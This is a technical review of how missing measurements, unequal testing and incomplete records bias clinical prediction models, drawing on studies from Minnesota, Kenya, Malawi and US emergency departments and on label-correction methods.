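Poorer children do not always get worse predictions. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024) trained four types of model to recognise new obesity in 9,554 children in the Philadelphia area. The models did somewhat better for African American children and those on Medicaid, perhaps because the most predictive diagnoses were more common among them. However, the study kept a matched pair only if both children had a body mass index measurement at two particular visits, which removed about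 90% of the original pairs. It therefore shows little about children with incomplete records.

### Household and neighbourhood

Many studies measure poverty by neighbourhood instead. The Area Deprivation Index, for example, ranks small census areas by their social and economic conditions, either nationally or within a state. This can misclassify poor families in comfortable areas as well off and well-off families in poor areas as deprived. *Rural–urban health disparities for mood disorders and obesity in a midwestern community* explains that this misclassification is one reason HOUSES exists.

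The choice of measure mattered in the asthma study. By the national area index, only six children in the test set lived in the most deprived quarter of areas. None of them had an exacerbation, so a balanced error could not be calculated for the group.

Area measures are attractive because clinics rarely have better data. *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes* examined the records of 12 million US adults in Epic Cosmos, a database that pools records from many health systems. Facts about individual patients, such as financial strain or transport needs, were available for 11% to 32% of them, depending on the fact and the patient's racial or ethnic group. Neighbourhood scores were available for nearly everyone because they require only an address.

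But addresses can also be missing. In *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, 52.9% of 92,425 Canadian patients had no deprivation score because their postal codes were missing or incomplete. In the asthma study, 38% of children lacked an area score and 6% lacked a HOUSES score.

Some of the same Mayo researchers have since compared the two kinds of measure in a larger study, on dementia. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* (Liu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used five years of diagnoses to predict dementia in the following year. One cohort was 3,041 people in a research study in Olmsted County, in which specialists assessed every participant for dementia. The other was 19,572 people from the county's ordinary health records, with diagnosis codes as the label.

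Household and neighbourhood measures identified largely different people. Of the 652 people in the research cohort whose homes ranked in the poorest quarter, 12% lived in an area classed as deprived by national standards and 40% in one classed as deprived by Minnesota standards.

Liu and colleagues also counted the years in which a person had no recorded visit, a direct but crude measure of how complete the records are. The table shows this measure alongside the extra balanced error for the poorer group in a random forest, one of their four models.

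| Cohort and measure of poverty | Years without a visit per 100 people, poorer group | Same, other people | Extra error for the poorer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research cohort, household | 17 | 12 | 8% |
| Research cohort, area (national ranking) | 16 | 13 | 8% |
| Research cohort, area (state ranking) | 11 | 14 | 30% |
| County records, area (national ranking) | 71 | 54 | 7% |
| County records, area (state ranking) | 59 | 54 | 6% |

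In four of the five comparisons, the poorer group had more empty years. The differences are small relative to the total of 500 years for every 100 people. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone with no record in the five years, so people with the worst access to care are absent.

The third row is hard to reconcile with the idea that empty years cause the errors. People in areas that were deprived by Minnesota's standards had slightly fewer empty years than others, yet the error gap between the two groups was the largest in the table. Missed diagnoses in the label also cannot explain the gaps in the research cohort, because everyone there had the same assessment. The gaps remained even though the models had an input marking each year without a visit.

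These gaps are uncertain too. Liu and colleagues report that almost all of them are statistically significant, but they seem to have treated 1,000 computer-generated resamples as independent observations in their tests, which would make nearly any difference significant. Most of the confidence intervals overlap. In the household comparison, the extra error was confined to men, and error was no higher for women from the poorest quarter of homes than for other women.

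They then added artificial patients, built from similar real ones, until the training data held as many poor people as others. This restored no missing data, but the household gap shrank from 8% to 2% in the random forest and from 18% to 4% in naive Bayes. This suggests that the shortage of poor people in the training data was part of the problem, although nobody tested whether the improvement was larger than chance. Balancing by household also roughly tripled the random forest's gap between nationally deprived areas and others, but the test data included only about 40 people from deprived areas, so a change that large could easily be due to chance.

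The services near a patient's home can also affect their records, since results from an independent centre may never reach the patient's main record. *Lung cancer screening completion rates and neighborhood disadvantage among primary care patients* (2026) found that about 62% of one US health system's screening orders named a site outside the system or no site. The figure is not split by neighbourhood, so it doesn't show whether patients in poorer areas lose more results this way.

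### A stress score without its blood tests

Some measurements are missing from almost everyone's health records. The allostatic load index measures the wear that long-term stress leaves on the body by counting how many of ten measurements, from blood pressure to markers of inflammation, are unhealthy. It comes from a research study that could test every participant for all ten, and a team at Wake Forest University in North Carolina has been trying to calculate it from ordinary records.

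In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026) studied 707 adults who had recently started primary care at one hospital. Creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, was missing for 706 of them. C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, and homocysteine, an amino acid linked to heart disease, were each missing for 701. Doctors order these tests only when they suspect a particular problem. Staff take blood pressure at nearly every visit, and every patient had a reading. Haemoglobin A1c was missing for 57% of patients, cholesterol for 29% and albumin, a blood protein, for 21%.

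The original count treats a missing test as healthy, which gives the median patient 2 unhealthy results out of 10. If every missing test were counted as unhealthy, the median would be 7. If missing tests were left out, a third of the median patient's results would be unhealthy.

The choice made little difference to predictions of hospital admission. In logistic regression, every version of the single score had an AUC of 0.60 or 0.61 on patients held out from training. A separate model for each of the 16 patterns of missing tests had an AUC of 0.72 on its training patients but did worst on held-out patients.

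Weavil and colleagues do not compare richer and poorer patients. A test that 99% of people lack can hardly produce a large gap between the two groups, so any effect of poverty is more likely to come through tests that only some patients get, such as haemoglobin A1c.

### Recovering values from charts

A diagnosis can suggest the result of a missing test. A patient with diabetes, for instance, probably has high haemoglobin A1c. Clinicians at Wake Forest drew up 20 search terms of this kind, and four reviewers used them to search the charts of 100 patients, who had 413 missing values between them. The search took 100 hours over six months. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025) then compared the reviewers with software that looked for the terms in the descriptions of patients' diagnosis codes.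 They also asked a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to suggest more terms.

| Method | Search terms | Values recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chart reviewers | 20 | 45 (11%) |
| Software with the clinicians' terms | 20 | 51 (12%) |
| Software with the language model's terms | 656 | 3 (1%) |
| Same, after the model saw the clinicians' terms | 950 | 55 (13%) |
| Same, after clinicians removed poor matches | 79 | 45 (11%) |

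The language model contributed little. Without the clinicians' examples, its terms were almost useless, and with them, it added four values to the 51 that the clinicians' list had found. Clinicians then rejected some matches, including a few that their original list had produced. The term "infection", for example, had allowed a urinary tract infection to stand in for a high C-reactive protein. The model never read a patient's record, so the experiment does not show how well a language model could review charts.

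The reviewers and the final version of the software each recovered 45 values, but the two sets differed. The software filled in C-reactive protein for 28 patients and the reviewers for 10, while the reviewers recovered more kidney and homocysteine results. Nobody checked either set against blood tests. A value counted as recovered if a diagnosis made an unhealthy result plausible, but a patient whose diabetes is under control may have a normal haemoglobin A1c.

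Searching the written notes can work much better when the missing fact is something a clinician would have described. Juhn's group had earlier found that diagnosis codes identified 31% of children who met the criteria for asthma, while software that read the notes identified 81% to 85%. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review, describes another project in which extracting vital signs from notes reduced the missing values by 31%. Software can find uncoded asthma from notes about wheezing, but it can't recover the result of a blood test that nobody ordered.

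Lotspeich and colleagues then applied the final list to all 1,000 patients in their sample and filled 531 of 4,009 missing values. The method marked all 531 as "unhealthy" because it cannot infer a healthy result. It also relies on existing diagnoses, so it has almost nothing to match for patients who rarely see a doctor, even if they are as ill as patients with many visits and diagnosis codes. Used on its own, the method could therefore make records more complete for people with good access to care and leave other people's records unchanged.

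## Hospitals without the device, the test or the form

If a hospital has no instrument for a measurement, that measurement is missing for every patient there. A model trained on records from many hospitals can then learn from the missing values what kind of hospital a patient is in. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Kenya, where researchers have followed a group of public hospitals for years while their equipment and paperwork changed.

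### The Kenyan network

The Clinical Information Network began in 2013 with the children's wards of 14 public hospitals, in partnership with the health ministry, the Kenya Paediatric Association and a research programme based at the Kenya Medical Research Institute. Staff on these wards write their notes on paper. *Improving documentation of clinical care within a clinical information network* (Tuti, Bitok and colleagues, 2016) describes how a clerk at each hospital types up to 350 items per child into a shared database after the child leaves the ward. The clerk can correct typing errors but cannot add anything that doctors and nurses did not write down.

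A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger or toe and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Kenyan guidelines recommend giving oxygen to children with a reading below 90%, and a national training course has since 2013 recommended taking a reading for every sick child.

*Pulse oximetry adoption and oxygen orders at paediatric admission over 7 years* (Tuti, Aluvaala and colleagues, 2021) covers 132,737 admissions to 18 of the network's hospitals between 2014 and 2020. Of the children admitted, 48.8% had an oximeter reading at admission. Eight of the 13 hospitals in the network at the start were taking no readings then, while the hospital that used oximeters most took readings for 65% of children. By the last quarter of 2020, the share across all hospitals was 81.5%. Some hospitals improved steadily, some moved between high and low use, and two never really adopted the device. Which hospital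 admitted a child had more influence on whether the child got a reading than the child's symptoms did.

*Variability in the use of pulse oximeters with children in Kenyan hospitals* (Enoch, English and colleagues, 2019) found that 13 of the original 14 hospitals owned at least one oximeter, and that the typical ward had one. Two of the 13 never used theirs, and the others used them for between 7% and 75% of children. In interviews, staff described devices already in use on another child, flat batteries, probes too large for babies and repairs that took months. Kenya has a central process for buying drugs but none for equipment like this.

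A missing oxygen level can therefore mean that the hospital had no oximeter, that the oximeter was broken, or that a clinician chose not to use it. In another 5,525 admissions, the notes showed that someone had taken a reading but did not include the value. The database has the same blank in all these cases.

### What forms and feedback changed

The network encourages hospitals to use a standard admission form with a checklist of symptoms, signs and measurements. *Implementation of a structured paediatric admission record for district hospitals in Kenya* traces the idea to a 2002 survey, which found hospital data too poor to support even crude measures of performance. In the 2021 oximeter study, the odds of a reading were about twice as high when staff used the form. The form may not explain the whole difference, since a well-run ward is more likely to stock the form and maintain its oximeter.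 Enoch and colleagues found higher oximeter use even when a child's file contained a form that staff had not filled in, which fits that explanation.

The evidence for feedback is somewhat better. Every two to three months, the research team sent each hospital a report on how completely its staff had recorded 16 core signs. Recording of these signs improved more than recording of all 49 items the team tracked. For example, staff recorded the child's level of consciousness and ability to drink in 64% of admissions during a hospital's first three months in the network and in 95% later. A general improvement in record-keeping would have affected all 49 items, so the larger gain for the 16 suggests that feedback helped. But the study had no comparison hospitals without feedback, and staff may have considered the core signs more important anyway.

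Newborn units joined the network later. *Improving in-patient neonatal data quality* (Tuti, Aluvaala and colleagues, 2022) covers 80,060 admissions to 20 of them. The baby's sex was missing from 1% of records, and 6% lacked the doctor's note on whether the baby had a blue tinge around the mouth, a sign of low oxygen. On the nurses' charts, the first oximeter reading (or a note about blueness in its place) was missing for 48% of babies, breathing rate for 38% and temperature for 34%. Counting breaths takes only a watch, so a lack of devices cannot be the whole explanation. Nurses' workload and the charts probably matter too. A new monitoring chart came into use in 2019, and the number of babies with a full set of vital signs rose by about 7.6% from each month to the next. Hospitals still differed widely. The median share of babies with a full set was 44%, and the middle half of the figures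 ranged from 0% to 91%.

How often hospitals record a measurement can also change abruptly. According to *Adoption of paediatric and neonatal pulse oximetry by 12 hospitals in Nigeria*, only 3.3% of children had a recorded reading before a project to introduce routine oximetry. Within 6 to 12 months of its start, the hospitals typically had readings for more than 90%. Any model trained on the earlier records would have received very different inputs a year later.

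### When a hospital buys an oximeter

The numbers in this example are invented. Hospital A has an oximeter and takes a reading from every child, while hospital B has no oximeter. Each admits 1,000 children, of whom 100 have low blood oxygen. In hospital A, 20 of those 100 children die, and 18 of the other 900 die. Hospital B also has fewer nurses and a smaller oxygen supply, and twice as many children die in each group (40 and 36).

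A developer trains a model on all 2,000 records, using the oxygen level and a missing-value indicator as inputs. The model predicts a 20% risk of death for a low reading, 2% for a normal reading and 7.6% for no reading. The first two figures come entirely from hospital A and the third entirely from hospital B, so the indicator identifies the hospital. On these records, the model predicts the right number of deaths at each hospital.

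Hospital B then buys oximeters and measures every child, but nothing else about its care changes. The model now gives hospital B's children the risks it learned from hospital A's data.

| Situation, per 1,000 children | Deaths predicted | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, with an oximeter | 38 | 38 |
| Hospital B, without one | 76 | 76 |
| Hospital B, after buying oximeters | 38 | 76 |
| Hospital A, while its oximeter is broken | 76 | 38 |

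The predicted risk in hospital B halves, although the children are in as much danger as before. Suppose staff call a senior doctor whenever the predicted risk is above 5%. After the purchase, they would call one only for the 100 children with low readings, and not for 36 of the 76 children who die.

The model has also become better at ranking the children in hospital B. Its AUC there has risen from 0.5, when it gave every child the same risk, to 0.73. An audit based only on AUC would show an improvement. Oximeters might save lives by showing who needs oxygen, but the predictions would be right only if deaths in hospital B fell by half.

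Real hospitals rarely measure all children or none, so the indicator usually reflects clinicians' choices as well as equipment. Still, a World Health Organization dataset on childhood pneumonia closely resembles the example. *In-hospital mortality risk stratification in children aged under 5 years with pneumonia* (Hooli, King and colleagues, 2023) covers 164,244 children from 26 of the dataset's studies, of whom only 27.8% had an oxygen reading. Children with a reading were less likely to die. But 85% of the children without one came from a single surveillance programme in Malawi, which recorded no oxygen levels between 2001 and 2012. In that programme 6.0% of children died, compared with 3.0% in the other 25 studies combined. A missing-value indicator trained on this dataset would mainly identify the Malawian programme. In a later Malawian study in the same dataset, 87% of children had readings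 and 3.1% died, but the country had by then introduced a pneumonia vaccine, so the lower death rate cannot be attributed to oximeters alone.

Hospitals in rich countries also change what they measure. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections at a Belgian hospital, reports that doctors there rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of the model's inputs, after 2017. It calls for research on how missing-value indicators perform when practice changes like this.

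### Testing a model in other hospitals

The RISC-Malawi model estimates the risk that a child with pneumonia will die in hospital. Its inputs are oxygen level, arm circumference (a measure of malnutrition), sex, wheezing and consciousness. In *Pediatric prognostic models predicting inhospital child mortality in resource‐limited settings*, Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023) tested it on 50,669 children in 20 hospitals in a Kenyan network. Oxygen level was missing for 41.3% of them, compared with 14.7% in the Malawian data used to develop the model. Arm circumference was missing for nearly half of the children in each country.

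Ogero and colleagues imputed the missing values, assuming they were missing at random. The model ranked children by risk of death almost as well as it had in Malawi, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.79, but the actual odds of death were roughly twice the predicted odds. This difference cannot be attributed to missing oxygen levels alone, because more of the Kenyan children died (8.7%, compared with 3.2% in Malawi), and the Kenyan children may have been sicker or had worse care. Imputation is also hard to check in a hospital that took no readings, because the estimates have to come from children treated elsewhere.

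The readings themselves may be unreliable. Ogero and colleagues counted 8,949 children with pneumonia and an oxygen level below 90%, while the 2021 oximeter study found only 4,510 children with levels that low among admissions for all illnesses. Both studies draw on the same network. The later one covers more hospitals and an extra year, but this seems too little to explain the difference.

A missing field on a form can limit testing as much as a missing device. Three other models, developed in Uganda, use a coma score that only six of the 20 Kenyan hospitals collected. Those six did so because a malaria vaccine study had introduced it there. The main test therefore covered 10,782 children. When Ogero and colleagues substituted a simpler consciousness scale, they could include 86,784 children from all 20 hospitals, but the models performed worse.

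Researchers often exclude patients or hospitals with too many gaps in their data. Awasthi, Pandey and Mishra (2023), in *Identifying risk of death in children hospitalized with community-acquired pneumonia*, tested a different pneumonia score in northern India only on children with an oximeter reading, and their analysis included 6,745 of the 10,943 children screened. *Application and Validation of Geospatial Foundation Model Data* (2025), which predicted the activity of clinics in Malawi, excluded clinics with many missing or zero values and acknowledges that this may have biased the results. Such exclusions are often unavoidable, but they leave little evidence of how well these tools work in the hospitals with the least equipment.

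Including many hospitals does not solve the problem if researchers report only the combined result. In the invented example, hospital B might buy oximeters in the same year that hospital A's oximeter breaks. The model would then correctly predict a total of 114 child deaths across the two hospitals, even though its prediction for each hospital would be wrong by a factor of two.

In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this in American intensive care. Their method gives each patient a set of possible outcomes (death, survival, both or neither) that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. They adjusted it separately for patients with and without a measurement that some hospitals recorded much more often than others. With the hospitals combined, this brought the group furthest from the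 90% target 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points closer to it, depending on the model. When they assessed 76 hospitals individually, the gain shrank to 0.5 points or less for two models and became a loss of 0.2 points for the third. These differences are small, and the loss could be due to chance, but part of the apparent gain came from opposite errors at different hospitals cancelling out.

### Using only what every hospital records

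A developer can avoid depending on a device by leaving its readings out of the model. In the invented example, a model without oxygen levels or the indicator would give every child a risk of 5.7%. That figure would stay the same if a hospital bought an oximeter, but it would be too high for hospital A and too low for hospital B, and it would not help anyone decide which child to see first. Real models have other inputs, so leaving out the readings should harm their predictions less.

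In *Derivation and validation of a novel risk assessment tool to identify children*, Rees, Colbourn and colleagues (2022) used data on 27,388 children in 20 countries to develop the pneumonia score later tested in India. Its inputs include age, weight, breathing rate, convulsions and oxygen level, and its AUC was 0.83. Because some hospitals have no oximeter, Rees and colleagues also tested the score without oxygen levels. However, they gave priority to studies in which at least 70% of children had a reading and used only complete records, so even that test is weak evidence of how the score would perform in poorly equipped hospitals. An average over all children can also hide a larger loss of accuracy among those with low oxygen and few outward signs. Enoch and colleagues cite evidence that oximeters identify 20% to 30% more children with low oxygen than clinical signs alone.

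Researchers have also built two models that predict deaths among newborns in Kenyan hospitals without using oximeter readings or laboratory tests. One uses signs such as convulsions and difficulty feeding, the other uses the treatments doctors prescribe at admission, and both use birth weight and sex. Tuti, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of inpatient neonatal mortality prediction models in high-mortality settings*, tested them in 15 hospitals other than the one where they were developed. The AUC was 0.83 for the signs model and 0.78 for the treatments model. Both greatly overestimated the risk of death until the researchers refitted them on newer data, and even then the signs model predicted too many deaths in some hospitals and too few in others.

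The treatments model also depended on a paper treatment sheet, which was missing from 16% of files, and the researchers had to exclude those babies. Doctors' prescriptions also depend partly on what the hospital has in stock, so differences in resources still affect this model to some extent.

Another option is to keep the measurement but train the model to work with or without it, by deleting values from some of the training records. *SHIFT* (2026) reports that this improved predictions of cancer survival across institutions that had recorded different genetic data, even for patients with complete data. The method's success elsewhere would depend on whether the artificial gaps resemble the real ones. A model trained on hospital A's records with readings deleted at random would assign a 3.8% risk to a child without a reading, which is half the actual death rate in hospital B.

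## Untested emergency patients counted as healthy

When doctors define a disease by a laboratory test, patients who never had the test have no label. Developers often assume these patients were healthy.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the standard example. Many definitions of sepsis require a blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow microbes from the patient's blood. Patients without a culture cannot meet these definitions, so they count as free of sepsis in the training data. The same convention is often used for models that predict infections caught in hospital.

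Developers count untested patients as healthy for practical reasons. Reading every patient's full chart would give better labels, but it costs too much for a database of hundreds of thousands of visits. Leaving out untested patients would discard much of the data, and the resulting model might work only for the kind of patient who gets tested, while hospitals want a score for everyone. The assumption is also right for most untested patients, since clinicians mostly skip tests for patients who don't seem to need them. But it biases the labels when clinicians test some groups less readily than others.

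### From illness to recorded label

In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) use five variables to describe the problem. A is the patient's group, such as race or sex, and X is the features the model uses, such as age and vital signs. T is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 if not. Y is 1 if the patient truly has the condition, and L is the label in the training data.

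The features influence the illness. The decision to test depends on the features and also on the group. The label then follows from the illness and the test together:

L = Y × T

A patient who is ill and had the test gets a label of 1, and everyone else gets 0. The model assumes that the test is always right and that X contains every direct cause of the illness.

Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" for a difference in overall testing rates between two groups:

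P(T = 1 | group 1) ≠ P(T = 1 | group 2)

Undertesting, by contrast, is a gap at the same level of risk, r. Group 2 is undertested relative to group 1 if

∫ max(0, P(T = 1 | r, group 1) − P(T = 1 | r, group 2)) dr > 0

Disparate censorship and undertesting can each occur without the other. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients in group 1 are at high risk, compared with 400 of 1,000 in group 2, and that clinicians test every high-risk patient and nobody else. The testing rates are 20% and 40%, which is disparate censorship, but no one is undertested. If clinicians instead tested only half of the high-risk patients in group 2, both rates would be 20%, so there would be no disparate censorship, but group 2 would be undertested.

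Less testing does not always mean more missed illness. *Racial differences in urine testing of febrile young children* found that Black children in emergency departments had fewer urine tests and fewer diagnoses of urinary infection than other children, but no higher rate of missed diagnoses or unplanned return visits. Practice guidelines since 2011 had treated Black race as a sign of lower risk. An infection that cleared up by itself or was treated at another clinic might not have counted as missed.

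### Equal illness, unequal tests

In this invented example, two groups are equally ill, and clinicians test 60% of one and 40% of the other, regardless of who is ill.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Patients tested | 600 | 400 |
| Recorded cases | 60 | 40 |
| Ill patients labelled healthy | 40 | 60 |
| Risk the model learns if its inputs reveal the group | 6% | 4% |
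| Risk the model learns if they do not | 5% | 5% |

If the inputs reveal the group, the model learns that group 2 is at lower risk. A hospital that followed up everyone with a score above 5% would follow up all of group 1 and none of group 2. With other features in the model, a patient in group 2 would need a true risk of 15% to get the same score as a patient in group 1 with a true risk of 10%. Ranking within each group would still be correct, so comparing the two groups' AUCs would not reveal the bias. Chang and colleagues therefore also measure how often an ill patient in one group scores higher than a healthy patient in the other.

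Deleting the group from the inputs may not help, because other features, such as home address, can identify it. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tested a related effect by putting wrong labels on one subgroup of mammograms at a time, including those from a particular manufacturer's scanner. Setting the model's threshold on wrong labels rather than correct ones changed how it performed on the subgroups. The size of this effect depended on how large the mislabelled subgroup was and how easily a model could recognise it.

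If the two groups have the same features and the same link between features and illness, and no input reveals the group, the model makes the same errors for both, so there is no performance gap. But it still predicts half the true risk for everyone, and clinicians have missed more cases in group 2.

### When one group is at higher risk

Real groups usually differ in their features, and the effect on a model then depends on which group clinicians undertest. In the next invented example, patients have either mild or severe features, and the model's inputs include the features but not the group.

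| | Mild features | Severe features |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the lower-risk group | 800 | 200 |
| Patients in the higher-risk group | 200 | 800 |
| True risk in both groups | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded risk if clinicians test only 20% of the lower-risk group | 3.6% | 16.8% |
| Recorded risk if clinicians test only 20% of the higher-risk group | 8.4% | 7.2% |

Undertesting the lower-risk group makes the predicted risks too low but leaves them in the right order. A hospital that followed up the 1,000 patients with the highest scores would choose those with severe features and find 200 of the 300 cases, just as it would with complete testing.

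Most patients with severe features belong to the higher-risk group, which is undertested, so most of their illness goes unrecorded and the model predicts slightly lower risk for severe features than for mild ones. The hospital would then find only 100 of the 300 cases, including 20 of the 180 in the higher-risk group. If clinicians tested more than about 29% of that group, the model would correctly predict higher risk for severe features, though the predicted risks would be too close together.

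Chang and colleagues proved a related result under stricter assumptions, including that the features fully determine illness and that clinicians test everyone above a risk threshold. When they simulated undertesting of the lower-risk group, the difference in AUC between the groups never exceeded 0.01, even when clinicians missed nearly all of that group's cases. Undertesting the higher-risk group widened the difference as more cases went unrecorded.

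They also considered groups in which the same features indicate different risks. Heart attacks, for example, may cause different symptoms in women and men. If clinicians decide whom to test by the symptoms typical of men, they will miss many high-risk women, and a model will learn to treat those women's symptoms as harmless. In theory, there is no performance gap if clinicians' testing follows each group's own pattern of risk, even if they set a higher bar for testing one group. In the simulations, gaps grew as testing departed from that pattern.

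### The matched emergency visits

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared laboratory testing of Black and White adults in two US emergency departments. One was at Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor and the other at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose records form part of MIMIC-IV, a public dataset that many developers use to train medical AI.

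The researchers paired each visit by a Black patient with one by a White patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency from 1 to 5) at the same hospital, and excluded visits they could not match. This left 235,830 visits, with 94,320 in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan. The matched sample included 51% of Black patients' visits in Boston and 69% in Michigan.

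In Boston, before matching, 69.6% of White patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits included a complete blood count, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. After matching, the difference was 1.7 points. The table lists the four tests with significant differences at both hospitals. Metabolic panels measure salts, sugar and kidney function, and troponin tests check for heart damage.

| Test, matched visits | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Michigan |
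|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

The University of Michigan's press release *Accounting for bias in medical data* (2024) reports testing rates up to 4.5% higher for White patients than for Black patients with the same age, sex, complaint and triage score. All four differences above are smaller, and the largest is for troponin, which Black patients received more often.

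The blood culture is the most important test for a sepsis model. If the matched groups in Boston were equally likely to have an infection, and infected patients' chances of getting a culture differed between the groups in the same proportion as the overall culture rates, Black patients would have about 8% fewer recorded infections. This is much smaller than the 33% shortfall in the example with 60 and 40 recorded cases.

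Bias is only one possible explanation for the differences in testing. Patients with the same complaint and triage score can still differ in how ill they are, and the matching did not include other illnesses or medical history. White patients were more likely to be admitted to hospital (in Boston, 37.7% compared with 35.0%), and comparing admitted and discharged patients separately narrowed some of the differences. But admission may be biased, so adjusting for it could hide unequal treatment. Triage scores could be biased too, although the results were similar without them.

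White patients may also have had unnecessary tests, and Black patients may have had unnecessary troponin tests. Chang and colleagues could not judge which tests were appropriate. Another study, reported by Medical Xpress (2024), examined emergency and hospital care in four US states for patients whose final diagnosis was only a symptom, such as chest pain or fainting. Among those discharged from emergency departments, Black patients had 26% lower odds of having had a related test. Since these tests had not led to a specific diagnosis, some of the difference could be due to overtesting of White patients.

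The same difference in testing rates could come from extra tests on healthy White patients or from missed tests on ill Black patients. The extra tests would come back negative and leave the labels unchanged, but the missed tests would leave ill patients labeled as healthy.

### Estimating the missing labels

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a way to train on all patients without assuming that the untested ones are healthy. The method adapts expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model to them.

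1. Train an illness model on tested patients only. Separately, train a testing model that estimates each patient's chance of being tested from their features and group.
2. Give each tested patient their actual result as a label. Give each untested patient the illness model's current estimate, such as 0.2, instead of 0. This is the expectation step.
3. Retrain the illness model on all patients, using these labels and a correction based on the testing model. This is the maximisation step.
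4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the training minimises this quantity, summed over patients:

loss(q, p) + q × loss(L, p × t)

Here p is the illness model's new prediction, q is the estimated label from step 2, L is the original label and t is the estimated chance of a test. The loss is cross-entropy, which grows as a prediction moves away from its label. The first part keeps p close to q. The second part lowers predictions for untested patients, and lowers them more when similar patients usually get tested.

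For an untested patient with an estimated label of 0.2, the value of p that minimises the formula for that patient alone is about 0.17 if similar patients have a 90% chance of being tested, and about 0.197 if they have a 10% chance. Predictions for rarely tested groups therefore stay closer to the estimated label, which offsets the tendency of ordinary training to underestimate their risk. The method assumes that illness and testing are unrelated among patients with the same features, so the correction adds no new evidence about the patient.

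Chang and Wiens first evaluated the method on simulated patients. In one set of simulations, clinicians tested 25% of patients, and tested the lower-risk group twice as often as the higher-risk group. The median AUC was 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy, 0.787 for the new method and 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients. But the new method was more consistent across simulated diseases, with a lowest AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for the model trained only on tested patients. The new method also had the smallest median difference in performance between the two groups.

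The researchers then used records of 5,301 Black and White patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston dataset. About 90% had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded sepsis labels as correct. They simulated clinicians testing fewer patients, with one group tested 1.5 times as often as the other, and relabelled ill patients without a simulated test as healthy. The method's median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the original labels. An uncorrected model trained on the biased labels did worse than random, according to the University of Michigan.

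Most of the damage from the simulated bias could therefore be repaired, but even the model with the original labels was poor at recognising sepsis. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller difference between the groups, although one of those three had an AUC of only 0.342. No method reduced the difference well at low testing rates, and Chang lists this as a problem for future work in the slides *Measuring and Mitigating the Impact of Biases in Laboratory Testing*.

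### When clinicians know more than the model

The method's most doubtful assumption in an emergency department is that the model's features capture everything that affects both testing and illness. A doctor may order a test because a patient looks grey or says the pain began on the stairs, and the record may contain neither fact.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that a model trained only on tested patients can perform badly on untested ones. They trained three models on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries. The models predicted who would need a stent or bypass operation, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among patients who had the test. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits without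 catheterisation or a stress test, and checked the scores against serious heart events and deaths in the next 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

The likely reason is that doctors rarely send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with a high rate of disease among tested patients, and the model learns to associate it with disease, even though it is a good sign in untested patients. Models trained on a Chinese dataset to detect types of heart attack that usually show on an ECG did better in the same untested patients, with AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The 30-day outcomes are an imperfect check because some of these events had causes other than a missed heart attack.

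Schubert and colleagues did not test the expectation-maximisation method, but it could have the same error because it starts from a model trained on tested patients. In their simulation, reweighting the tested patients prevented the reversal when the weights used the true chance of a test, which took into account information that only the clinician had, but not when the weights were based on the model's inputs alone.

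### Other ways to correct the labels

A related method from a different research team uses the stage of the disease at diagnosis, because clinicians tend to find disease later in groups they test less often. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, use a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states (no disease, early disease and late disease) from occasional observations (test results). The model estimates how many undiagnosed people would have had a diagnosis if doctors had tested them as often as a well-monitored group. Researchers can then train an ordinary prediction model on the corrected labels.

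In simulations, the underdiagnosed group had 1.34 times as many cases as a standard model predicted, and 1.02 times as many as the corrected model did. In British records on kidney disease, the ratio for patients without diabetes, whom doctors test much less often, fell from 1.55 to 1.01. The kidney case count appears to include the method's own estimates of missed diagnoses, so this comparison is not an independent check. The method also assumes that disease never improves, that tests are perfect and that doctors test everyone with late disease at the same rate. These assumptions suit slowly progressing kidney disease better than sepsis, which can develop and resolve within days.

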